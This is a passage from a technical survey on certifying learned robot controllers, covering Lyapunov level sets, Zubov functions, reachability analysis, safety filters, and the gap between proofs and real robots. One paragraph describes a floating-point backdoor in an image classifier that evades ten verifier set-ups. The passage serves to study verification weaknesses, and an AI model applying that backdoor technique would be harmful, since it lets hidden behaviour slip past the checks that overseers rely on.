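The area inside such a contour line is a *level set*, the set of states where $V \le c$. The lowest value of $V$ on the edge of the cart's box is 0.83, so the level set fits inside the box for any smaller $c$. It is an ellipse that covers up to 59% of the box, and the stability proof holds only for starting states inside it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) applies the same rule to a controller that holds an iron ball in the air, a system with three state variables.

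In higher dimensions, level sets fill much less of a box. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports the share of the box that its method could show to be invariant, meaning that trajectories starting in that part never leave it. For a ring of coupled variables, this share fell from 87% with two states to 0.85% with eight. Most of the drop is due to geometry, since the largest ball that fits in a box covers 79% of it in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight.

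Requiring $V$ to fall throughout the box can also make a good certificate fail. The balancing robot with commands limited to ±1 cannot recover from a lean beyond 1. No controller can therefore pass the check on a box from −2 to 2, even though the robot is stable on a smaller interval. For this reason, the conditions in the tutorial by Li and colleagues apply only inside a level set.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor with ten states and proved that its closed loop contracts throughout a large box. The box is 20 m wide in each direction and includes speeds up to 5 m/s per axis and roll and pitch up to 22.5°. Contraction brings two trajectories together only while they and the shortest path between them stay in the box, and the proof does not show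 that they stay there. In the simulations, some trajectories left the box and came back, but the proof does not guarantee their return.

The theorem guarantees tracking if a tube around the planned path fits inside the box. For a quadrotor meant to hover, the tilt limit of 0.39 radians restricts the tube. By the paper's simplest test, the starting state must then be within $0.39/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.056$ of the planned one. If the only error is in position, that is less than 6 cm in a box 20 m wide. Tracking may be guaranteed from a larger set of starting states, because the test is crude.

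### Training against the verifier

In *counterexample-guided* training, when a proof fails, the verifier returns a state where the condition fails. The trainer adds this state to the data and adjusts the networks, and the verifier runs again.

Suppose a robot obeys $\dot x = x + x^3 + u$ with the controller $u = -kx$, and $V = x^2$ should fall for every $x$ between −1 and 1 except zero. This requires $k > 1 + x^2$ at all of them. The loop might run like this:

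| Round | $k$ | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | fails at $x=0.8$, which needs $k > 1.64$ |
| 2 | 1.7 | fails at $x=0.9$, which needs $k > 1.81$ |
| 3 | 1.9 | fails at $x=1$, which needs $k > 2$ |
| 4 | 2.1 | proved |

Each repair fixes one state, and the next counterexample appears nearby. In *certified training*, the verifier instead returns a bound over a whole region. For $|x| \le 1$, $1 + x^2 - k$ is at most $2 - k$, so training can make this bound negative without first finding individual counterexamples.

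Training on bounds also makes the later proof easier. A computed bound is the true worst case plus the looseness of the relaxation, and training reduces the sum. Training therefore favours networks with tight relaxations and leaves a margin, so the final proof needs fewer pieces. Harapanahalli and colleagues take this approach furthest by using a training loss that consists entirely of bounds, so the proof is complete once the loss reaches zero.

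They also had to write the condition in a form that bounds well. In the one-dimensional case, the contraction condition requires

$$S = 2\Theta^2 J + 2\Theta\dot\Theta + 2c\,\Theta^2 \ \le\ 0,$$

where $\Theta$ sets the measure of distance, $J$ is the slope of the closed loop and $c$ is the contraction rate. The same expression can be written as $2\Theta\,(\dot\Theta + \Theta(J+c))$. In their example $\Theta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, $\dot\Theta$ between −2 and −1.5, and $J$ between −1 and 1, with $c = 0.5$. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper limit of 1.5 for the expanded form and 0 for the factored form, so only the factored form proves the property.

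With ten states, $S$ is a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries are intervals. Checking every combination of end points would mean checking $2^{100}$ matrices, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The team enlarged the box in a hundred steps, retraining until the loss reached zero each time. This process took less than 11 minutes on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

Other teams use the same idea for Lyapunov functions. Ladner and colleagues report that the controller and Lyapunov function in the competition's quadrotor problems come from the method in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses input-convex and other structured networks that make $V$ positive away from the goal by construction, so the verifier has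 fewer conditions to check. The paper leaves systems with more states to future work.

### Zubov's equation and the edge of the region

A Lyapunov function can be valid and still certify only a small part of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes a function $W$ that reveals the whole region. $W$ is zero at the goal, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at its edge. The version that Li and colleagues use satisfies

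$$\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x) = -a\,(1+W(x))(1-W(x))\,\|x\|^p ,$$

where $f$ is now the closed-loop motion and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The solution is

$$W(x) = \tanh\!\Big(a\int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

with $x(t)$ the trajectory that starts at $x$. If the trajectory converges quickly, the integral is small. If it never converges, the integral is infinite and $W = 1$.

For the system $\dot x = -x + x^3$, with $a = 1$ and $p = 2$, the integral can be done by hand and gives

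$$W(x) = \frac{x^2}{2-x^2} .$$

This reaches 1 exactly at $x = \pm1$. The system returns to zero if it starts between these points and diverges if it starts beyond them.

For a controller that is still being learned, nobody knows $W$, so Li and colleagues learn both together. The controller's formula limits its command and fixes its value at the goal:

$$u(x) = c\,\tanh\!\big(N(x) - N(x^*) + \tanh^{-1}(u^*/c)\big),$$

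where $N$ is a network, $c$ is the command limit and $u^*$ is the command that holds the robot at the goal $x^*$. A second network with outputs between 0 and 1 serves as $V$, the approximation to $W$.

The first stage estimates the region of attraction:

1. Start with a small training box.
2. Select training states by gradient descent, one batch inside the current estimate of the region and another where $V$ is close to 1. Random states would rarely do, because the final region for a cart with a hinged pole fills less than 1% of its box.
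3. Train $V$ to satisfy Zubov's equation and to match short simulations, and train the controller to make $V$ fall. The simulations need only about 50 steps of a millisecond, because the value of $V$ at the end stands in for the rest of the integral.
4. At regular intervals, simulate trajectories from the estimated region and enlarge the box to include the farthest states on those that converge.

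In the second, counterexample-guided stage, a gradient search looks for states where $V$ fails to decrease, and training corrects these failures. The verifier, an extended version of α,β-CROWN, then has to prove that $V$ decreases wherever $c_1 < V \le c_2$ and that the motion points inwards wherever this region touches the edge of the box. If it finds a counterexample near one of the two thresholds, it moves that threshold and continues. The condition then covers fewer states, so earlier proofs remain valid.

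By the paper's theorem, every trajectory from $V \le c_2$ then enters $V \le c_1$ in finite time. The theorem as printed is slightly wrong because its condition leaves out the level $V = c_1$, so a trajectory could slow down as it nears that level and never enter the set. Including that level in the check fixes this. In the examples with two or four states, the unproved core $V \le c_1$ is less than 0.1% of the region.

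The team compared the method with three earlier ones, including *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. The table gives the region's average volume over five runs, in the units of each system's states, for seven of the eleven test cases.

| System | States | Best baseline | Two-stage method | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof, 3.6 s |
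| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 24 | 122 | proof, 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof, 21 h |
| PVTOL (simplified jump jet) | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | search found no counterexample |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search found no counterexample |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 43,100 | search found no counterexample |
| Quadrotor | 12 | – | 1.2 billion | simulated trajectories converged |

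The proofs for two-state systems each took about 4 seconds or less, while dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours on the same problems. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no verdict.

The headline gain is a region 150,000 times as large for the planar quadrotor, but no verifier has proved that region. The only proof for this system took 58 hours and shows that the state never leaves the smaller set $V \le 0.2$, not that the quadrotor reaches its goal from there. The comparison also favours the new method because the baselines work in a fixed box. The paper's figures imply that this box has a volume of about 2,700, so no method confined to it could have come within a factor of 2,400 of the new result. Part of the new volume is of little practical use because the enlarged box includes tilts of up to 12 radians, almost two full turns, and spins of 14 turns per second.

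Proofs support the gains for the systems with two and four states, but the smallest gain is below the factor of 5 stated in the abstract. By the paper's own averages, the region for the point mass is 2.3 times as large as the best baseline's.

On the cart-pole, all sampled trajectories converged after the first stage alone, but the verifier could not formally verify any of the controllers. After both stages, it verified all of them. Counterexample-guided training without the first stage failed every test. On the 12-state quadrotor, the second stage did not remove all counterexamples. Longer searches often found new ones, even though more than a million simulated trajectories had converged.

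### Enclosing every future state

*Reachability analysis* needs no Lyapunov function. It starts with a set $X_0$ of possible states and computes, step by step, sets that contain every state the robot can reach:

$$X_{t+1} \ \supseteq\ \{\, f(x,\pi(x)) : x \in X_t \,\},$$

where $f$ now gives the next state. If none of these sets touches an obstacle and one of them lies entirely inside the goal, the robot gets there safely from every start in $X_0$. The guarantee usually ends with the last computed step.

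Each set contains some states that the robot cannot reach, and the next step treats them as real. Take the balancing robot with $u = -1.5x$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, so that approximately

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + 0.1\,u_t .$$

Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1. The command then lies between −1.5 and 1.5. A program that combines these two ranges without accounting for the command's dependence on the state computes that the next state lies between −1.25 and 1.25. After ten steps, its interval is 9.3 times as wide as at the start. The state actually follows $x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t$, so the true range shrinks to 60% of its original width over the same ten steps.

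Rotation also causes growth, because an upright box around a tilted box is larger than the tilted box. This happens in the earlier example, where the state turns by 45° per step.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces both kinds of growth by treating several time steps as one large network. Its program, CLIPPER, bounds the dynamics above and below with linear functions, propagates these bounds in the same way as the controller's, and splits states or neurons where the result is too loose. It can also split the set of states at an intermediate step. With the same number of pieces, splitting at an intermediate step made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

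A comparison of CLIPPER with five other tools used 12 standard problems, eight of which have a true specification. CLIPPER proved six of those eight. The largest systems that any tool certified were an adaptive cruise control over 50 steps and the attitude control of a rigid body over 30 steps, each with six states. No tool certified the 12-state quadrotor. These results are for discrete time, and the continuous-time versions of the problems can behave differently.

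CLIPPER reports each set as an axis-aligned box. Another tool, CORA, uses *zonotopes*, which can be tilted, and was faster on three problems where the motion rotates the set. But CORA failed on two of the larger problems that CLIPPER completed.

### Reachability fast enough for planning

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, made reachability fast enough to use while a robot is moving. They write each set as

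$$x = c + Az + r, \qquad z \in Z,\quad r \in I,$$

where $c$ is a centre, $z$ ranges over a fixed box $Z$ and $I$ is a box of remaining errors. The term $Az$ keeps track of how the state depends on the start. For the balancing robot, the state is $z$, the command is $-1.5z$ and the next state is $0.95z$, with no false growth.

For continuous motion, the program bounds the controller's command at each control update by a linear function of $z$ plus an error. It then holds the command constant and encloses the motion until the next update by guessing an enclosure and checking it. Suppose $\dot x = -0.5x$ with $x(0) = 1$, and the guess is that $x$ stays between 0.9 and 1 for 0.1 seconds. Its rate of change is then between −0.5 and −0.45, so $x$ stays between 0.95 and 1. This range lies inside the guess, which confirms it. If the check fails, the program tries a larger guess.

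All sets have the same format, so a graphics card can process many at once. For learned dynamics in discrete time, the program was about 100 times as fast as standard linear bound propagation over all steps together, but its sets were slightly looser. The program is also differentiable, so training can penalise large sets. In tests with a quadrotor and a pushing task, this penalty made the sets much tighter and reduced accuracy only slightly.

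Long horizons remain difficult. The next table shows, for the quadrotor, how many times larger the computed sets were than boxes around densely sampled states.

| Horizon, relative to the standard one | 1× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics, planned commands | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Learned controller, 12 states | 1.9 | 3.8 | 18.6 |
| The same, starting set split in 8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

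These medians exclude runs in which the computed set became infinite, which happened in 42% of the learned controller's runs without splitting and 24% with splitting.

The largest test modeled six quadrotors connected by spring-like forces, with 72 states in total. The program computed sets enclosing two seconds of flight in 0.2 seconds. On average, these sets were 1.37 times as wide in position as the sampled sets. Another test used a ten-joint arm with 40 states. Neither test is described as using a learned controller, so they show the method's speed but do not certify a learned controller for a system that large.

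The planner samples many command sequences, computes the reachable sets for each, and adds a penalty if a set is unsafe or too large. If all the sampled sequences are unsafe, the planner still chooses one.

Shen and Chou also ran the planner on a real Kuka arm that pushed a T-shaped object around a forbidden area. The planner ran about ten times a second, or five with an extra refinement step. They describe this test as qualitative and give no success rate. The guarantee holds for the learned model of how the object moves, so its value on the real arm depends on the model's accuracy (discussed in "What a certificate leaves out on a physical robot").

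### A filter that overrides the controller

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified and certify a *safety filter* between it and the motors. With a barrier function $h$, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every update:

$$\min_{v \in U}\ \|v - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,v \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

A command that satisfies the barrier condition goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the closest one that does.

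For the balancing robot with commands limited to ±1, $h = 0.81 - x^2$ and $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the condition for a lean $x > 0$ is

$$u \ \le\ \frac{0.81}{x} - 2x .$$

At $x = 0.3$ this permits every available command. At $x = 0.8$ the command must be at most −0.59, so if the controller outputs 0.5, the filter sends −0.59 instead.

A major advantage of a filter is that its proof doesn't involve the learned controller, so the proof stays valid even if the controller has a billion parameters, takes camera images as input or changes every night. The proof is also easier, since it only has to show that *some* available command is safe at each state. Vertovec and colleagues verified a barrier function for the cart-pole in 36 minutes, whereas the Lyapunov proof for the cart-pole's learned controller took 21 hours. The comparison is only rough, because the two proofs cover different properties and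 ran on different computers, and the faster result involves a doubtful formula.

*ORN-CBF* (2025) reports tests of a learned filter on two real robots, a small ground robot and a Crazyflie quadcopter. The filter ran 200 times a second on the ground robot's own computer, but ran off board for the quadcopter.

However, a filter that keeps a robot safe can also prevent it from doing its job. If a broken controller for the balancing robot always outputs 0.5, the filter intervenes at a lean of 0.52. Under the filtered commands, $\dot x = 0.81/x - x$, so the robot never falls, but it comes to rest at $x = 0.9$, the edge of the safe set, instead of standing upright.

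*Winning a Won Game* (2026) shows the same effect on a four-legged robot with 36 states that has to jump across a 25 cm gap. The nominal controller walks towards the far side. In 1,000 simulated runs, a filter that only avoided failures rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that also steered the robot towards the far side often got it across, but the robot could still fall on landing. The proposed filter requires the robot to cross, land and stay safe afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often. It also worked on a real Unitree Go2. This filter does much of the controlling, and the evidence that it works comes from tests.

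A filter also changes the slope of the command. The broken controller has a slope of zero everywhere, but where the filter is active, the slope of the filtered command is between −5 and −3. A derivative bound proved for the learned controller alone therefore may not hold for the controller and filter together.

The barrier condition for $h$ must still be proved at every state in the safe set, within the motors' limits. Without that proof, the optimisation problem may have no solution at some state, and the program needs a fallback. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026), for example, presents a learned barrier function that can be moved to new obstacles without retraining. The study verified the barrier condition over whole regions for two planar systems, but checked it only at individual points for a quadrotor. Fallback commands without a certificate took over in 2–13%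 of steps, or 12 to 78 steps in a 30-second flight at 20 steps a second.

### The largest certified robots

The table lists some of the largest robot systems with a learned controller and a formal result of some kind as of late 2026.

| System | States | Controller's hidden layers | What the result covers | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor (Shen and Chou) | 12 | 64–64 | Future states from small starting boxes, over short horizons | no |
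| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | 32–32 | Contraction throughout a large box | no |
| Planar quadrotor (Li and colleagues) | 6 | not reported | The state never leaves one level set | no |
| Cart-pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | not reported | Every start in a level set leads close to the goal | no |

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds another simulated example, a quadrotor with six states, linear dynamics and a 32–32 controller, and encloses its future states over several steps. This list excludes the monotone systems with thousands of states from the section on network structure because they are not robots.

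The claims get weaker as the number of states grows. Only the cart-pole's controller is proven to bring it close to its goal from every start in a region. The ten-state quadrotor has a larger certified box and a proof that took minutes instead of hours, partly because training used the bounds directly. But the proof does not show that the state stays in the box, and it assumes that the motors can deliver any command. Li and colleagues limit the command and certify a level set. They identify the products in $\nabla V \cdot f$, which are hard to bound tightly, as the main obstacle beyond four states.

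No hardware test of the certificate has been reported for any of the four controllers in the table. The Kuka arm comes closest, but its computed sets cover planned pushes in a learned five-state model, not the low-level controller that moves the arm.

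## What a certificate leaves out on a physical robot

A certificate for a learned controller is a proof about a function, a region and sometimes a model of the robot. To get from there to the machine, an engineer needs a further argument: "the property was proved, so the robot is safe". It rests on six premises:

1. The function that runs on the robot is the one that the verifier analysed.
2. The verifier is correct.
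3. The robot's state stays in the certified region.
4. The sensors' error stays within the assumed bound.
5. The real dynamics differ from the model by no more than the assumed error.
6. The certified property is the one that safety requires.

If one of them is false, the robot can be unsafe even though the proof contains no mistake.

### The function that runs on the robot

Most of the proofs so far treat the controller as a function of real numbers. A processor uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in which $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in this format and as 1 in the 64-bit format. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1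 in both.

Rounding can break a shape constraint. The activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, is increasing everywhere in real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version returns 0.9375 at $x=15$ and 0.93749994 at $x=15.0000029$. The slope between those two inputs is about −0.02, while the true slope is 0.004. A network with non-negative weights and SoftSign neurons is therefore monotone in real arithmetic but may not be when it runs on the robot.

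No motor would notice a drop of 0.00000006. But the program's output moves in small jumps, so, as Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out, it has no Lipschitz constant at all. Let $\hat\pi$ be the program and $\pi$ the function that the verifier analysed. If rounding never moves the output by more than $r$, a proven Lipschitz constant $L$ for $\pi$ gives

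$$\|\hat\pi(x) - \hat\pi(y)\| \ \le\ L\,\|x-y\| + 2r .$$

Whether $r$ is small depends on the weights. Suppose a network for the balancing robot computes its command $-1.5x$ as $(-1.5x + 10^6) - 10^6$. In real arithmetic the two large numbers cancel and the slope is −1.5. But 32-bit numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so the command rounds to zero for every lean below about 2 cm. The robot then hovers at a lean of about 2 cm instead of returning to upright.

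Murray did much the same to a network that recognises handwritten digits, adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. This hardly changed its accuracy (98.33% compared with 98.40%). A certifier that assumes real arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, a search found a second image within the certified distance that the 32-bit network classified differently. The same search found no such images for three networks with ordinary weights. Rounding is probably harmless for most controllers too, but a proof in real arithmetic doesn't establish that.

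An attacker can exploit the difference more thoroughly by including a neuron that computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$. Its output depends on whether the processor uses 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so the rest of the network can behave differently in each case. Szász and colleagues built such an image classifier, which was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed such backdoors. Hardware can also change the result without an attacker. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

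The network the verifier analysed may also differ from the one running on the robot. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers train a network in one program, export it to another format for the verifier and run it with different software again. Each conversion can change details such as input scaling. If the robot's software multiplies distances by twice the factor used in training, every slope doubles, so a slope proven to be at most 1.5 could reach 3.

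There are two practical repairs for rounding:

- Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds the rounding error at every input in the region. The certificate then needs a larger margin. On five of six networks this cost few certificates, but on a classifier of small colour photographs the certified share fell by 27 percentage points. The method covers only activation functions that a computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes tanh.
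- According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds remain valid if the verifier follows the exact order of operations, precision and rounding used on the robot. This is realistic for a small network that runs in a fixed order on one processor. It is much harder on parallel hardware, where the order can change from run to run.

Verifying the robot's program code directly would avoid the problem, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code. On average, the verifiers returned the right verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%.

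### Bugs and tolerances in the verifier

A bug in a verifier can produce thousands of false proofs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies image classifiers from their Lipschitz constants. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a network and doubled those in the next. This leaves a ReLU network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the program computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

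The leading verifiers have had bugs too. The 206 planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* exposed errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every problem in one set, but its use of an external solver turned out to be unsound.

Numerical solvers add a further risk, even when they work as designed, because they accept constraints violated by less than a small tolerance. Suppose a sum-of-squares program is used to prove that a polynomial is never negative, and the solver returns a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is $-10^{-8}$, which it treats as zero. The polynomial could then be $x^2 - 10^{-8}$, which is negative for every $x$ between −0.0001 and 0.0001. If the polynomial stays far enough above zero, the engineer can require it to be at least $10^{-6}$ instead of zero, which absorbs an error of this size on a region of moderate size.

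A more general repair is to have the verifier output evidence that a simpler program can check using exact fractions. The mixed-integer proof for the two-neuron speed ramp had to show that no distance $d$ satisfies both $d \le 0.5$ and $d \ge 1.5$. Written as $d \le 0.5$ and $-d \le -1.5$, the two inequalities add up to the contradiction $0 \le -1$. The evidence is a pair of multipliers, 1 and 1, and the check is one addition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time for this check grows linearly with the size of the system, and the result does not depend on the solver's tolerance.

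The checker must also be correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that a mature verifier's code is too complex to prove correct in full, so researchers verify the checker instead. Marabou's built-in checker does not meet this standard because it is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove that the checker is sound.

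Marabou's proofs can become large because they grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). A comparable proof for the cart-pole's barrier function would have to cover millions of regions.

George and colleagues go further and formalize the network, its derivatives and the bound checking in Lean, a language whose small core checks every proof. They prove that automatic differentiation computes the true derivative for the supported networks, and every derivative bound depends on this. Several formulas in the earlier sections, such as the rule for the largest slope of tanh, were wrong as printed, and Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove them sound. The proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics cards.

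A machine-checked certifier can still issue a false certificate. Tobler and colleagues replaced the faulty program with one that computes in exact fractions, and they verified its code. The 24 certificates that Murray refuted came from this verified certifier. Its proof was correct but assumed that the network runs in exact real arithmetic. The certifier also took tens of hours to bound the matrix norms of one network, while Murray's method, which tracks its own rounding error, took 19.5 seconds. Murray developed the supporting proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT and checked them in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that ran the experiments is a separate, unverified Python program.

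### Staying in the region

A robot can leave its certified box, as the cart in the previous section did, unless the proof uses a level set inside the box. With a learned model, even a level set needs an extra margin.

Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ inside the region. Knuth and colleagues let the planner aim only for states at least $\varepsilon$ from the edge. The true next state is then also inside the region, so the error bound applies again at the following step. In their one-dimensional illustration, the region runs from −1 to 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.186, so the planner can use the interval from −0.81 to 1.81, which is 88% of the region. A six-dimensional cube with the same ratio of $\varepsilon$ to side length would keep only 45% of its volume.

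A shove from a person can push the robot's state outside the certified region. The software can detect this with little computation by comparing each state variable with its limits. Deciding what to do next is harder, because the certificate doesn't cover states outside the region, and the fallback controller needs separate evidence that it works there.

### Sensor error

A slope bound limits the effect of small sensor errors. If a distance sensor reads up to 5 cm too far and the speed controller's slope is at most 1.5, the arm moves at most 7.5 cm/s faster than intended. The proof can include this extra speed as a margin if the certified region also contains the false readings.

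The assumed limit on sensor error is a claim about the hardware. The four-legged robot in the opening section withstood orientation errors of 2° but not 3°, so a certificate for errors up to 2° would not rule out a failure if the sensor could drift to 3°. Some sensor failures cause errors too large for any useful limit. If the sensor misses a person entirely and reports 2 m of clear space, the arm runs at full speed, however small the slope of its controller. A second, independent sensor makes this less likely but adds cost, and the evidence that both rarely fail together is statistical.

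### Controllers that use a camera

If the input is a camera image, even defining the region is hard. Verifiers usually let each pixel vary within its own interval, but the resulting box does not correspond to the scenes a robot will meet.

In an image 32 pixels high, a vertical edge separates a black door from a white wall. If the camera turns slightly and the edge moves by one pixel, 32 pixels change from black to white. A box that contains both images must let each of those pixels vary independently between black and white. It therefore contains $2^{32}$, or about four billion, black-and-white patterns along the edge, and a verifier has to prove the property for all of them. The box still excludes the ordinary image in which the edge has moved by two pixels.

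One problem set in the verification competition concerns indoor object recognition from a moving camera. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it covers camera movements of about 0.01 mm and rotations of about 0.00025°. A robot's camera moves much further than that between two frames. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies of whole robot systems deal with camera images directly, because images have so many dimensions and lack the structure of positions and velocities.

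Recent work replaces the camera with a second network $g$ that generates an image from the robot's state. The verifier then analyses $\pi(g(x))$, which has only a few inputs. Two versions differ in what the image may depend on:

- *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) generates the image from the physical state alone. Part of the training objective is that the controller should respond to a generated image as it does to the real one.
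- *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds further variables, so that one state can produce different images. The method divides the starting states into cells and first samples each cell for failures. It then tries to prove the remaining cells safe by computing bounds forwards and backwards in time. In the experiments, sampling found most of the failing trajectories.

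Both methods' proofs cover only generated images. Glare, a dirty lens or a new poster on the wall may produce a real image that $g$ cannot generate from any input, and the proof then doesn't cover the controller's response to it. An engineer can compare real and generated images on recorded drives or flights, but this again gives only statistical evidence.

### How wrong the dynamics model may be

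A Lyapunov proof can tolerate a certain amount of model error. Suppose that, under the model $\dot x = \hat f(x)$, the function $V$ falls at a rate of at least 0.2 and its gradient never has a length above 4. The real robot follows $\dot x = \hat f(x) + e$, where $e$ is the model's error. Then

$$\dot V = \nabla V\cdot \hat f(x) + \nabla V \cdot e \ \le\ -0.2 + 4\,\|e\| .$$

$V$ cannot rise if the error in the state's rate of change is at most 0.2/4 = 0.05. With an error of 0.06, $V$ could rise at a rate of 0.04.

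The rate of 0.2 cannot hold close to the goal, where $V$ stops falling. The proof therefore shows only that the robot gets close to the goal, as in the earlier example of the balancing robot pushed by a gust.

To show that the error stays below 0.05, an engineer could use the formula of Knuth and colleagues from the section on samples, which adds the largest training error to a Lipschitz constant times the largest gap in the data. If the training error is at most 0.01 and the Lipschitz constant is 0.5, the gap can be at most 0.08. Covering a six-dimensional unit cube of states and commands this finely takes about 17 million measurements, or almost two days at 100 per second. Even then, the Lipschitz constant is still an estimate or an assumption.

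Kernel models offer another bound. Let $s$ be the smallest-norm kernel model that passes exactly through noise-free measurements of an unknown function $f$. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, state the standard result as

$$|f(x) - s(x)| \ \le\ P(x)\,\sqrt{\|f\|^2 - \|s\|^2} .$$

The factor $P(x)$ depends only on the kernel and the positions of the data, and is zero at the measured points and positive between them. For example, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and a single measurement of 2, $\|s\| = 2$ and $P$ is about 0.1 at a distance of 0.1 from the measured point. If the norm of $f$ is at most 3, the error there is at most 0.22. If the norm is really 6, the error can reach 0.56.

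Maddalena, Scharnhorst and colleagues (2020), in *KPC*, extended this kind of bound to noisy measurements and used it to plan commands that keep the true state within its limits. The guarantee is deterministic, but it assumes known limits on the noise and the norm of the true dynamics. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives a tight bound that also covers more complex kinds of noise, but it does not provide the limit on the norm.

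The norm is the weakest part of the argument. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reviews the known ways to characterise the norm and finds none that turns an engineer's practical knowledge into an upper limit on it. The paper also tests the effect of a wrong limit on a program that must optimise an unknown function without trying unsafe inputs, with a permitted failure probability of 1%. None of 10,000 runs failed with the correct norm, but 1,338 failed with an assumed norm of 2.5, which was too low. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that programs of this type cannot at present be guaranteed safe in practice while they depend on such a limit.

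Finite data alone give only a lower limit on the norm, so Wenzel and colleagues extrapolate. As the measurements become denser, the norm of the kernel model rises towards that of the true function, and for sufficiently smooth functions they prove how quickly the gap shrinks. Suppose the model's squared norm is 7, then 8, then 8.5 as the spacing halves each time. The increases also halve, so the squared norm seems to be approaching 9, which would make the true function's norm 3. The method needs noise-free measurements and does not cover the Gaussian kernel. It can also give a wrong estimate if the function has a ripple too fine for the data to show. Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm using random functions, and they used their estimate to tune the controller of a real inverted pendulum.

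*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes replacing the norm with an assumed Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. Suppose a controller setting scores 5 in a test, the noise is at most 0.2, and a score below 4 is unsafe. If the score never changes by more than 3 per unit of the setting, every setting within (5 − 0.2 − 4)/3 ≈ 0.27 of the tested one is safe. The limit on the rate of change is still an assumption, but an engineer can judge it more easily than a norm in a function space.

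All these bounds describe the robot that produced the data. A heavier payload or a worn gearbox changes the dynamics and may push the error above 0.05. The robot can compare its predictions with what it measures and stop when they differ too much. This check can show that the assumed bound is wrong, but it cannot confirm the bound at states the robot has not visited.

### Proving the right property

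The requirement $0 \le v'(d) \le 1.5$ was meant to make an arm slow down near people. A controller that always commands 1 m/s satisfies it everywhere, because its slope is zero. This controller would pass even a perfect verifier, but the arm would hit people within reach without slowing down. Adding a condition on the speed itself, such as $v(d) = 0$ for every distance below 0.49 m, fixes this. That condition is easy to verify, but the engineer first has to notice that it is missing. Most of the work is in listing the ways the robot could hurt someone, which a verifier cannot do.

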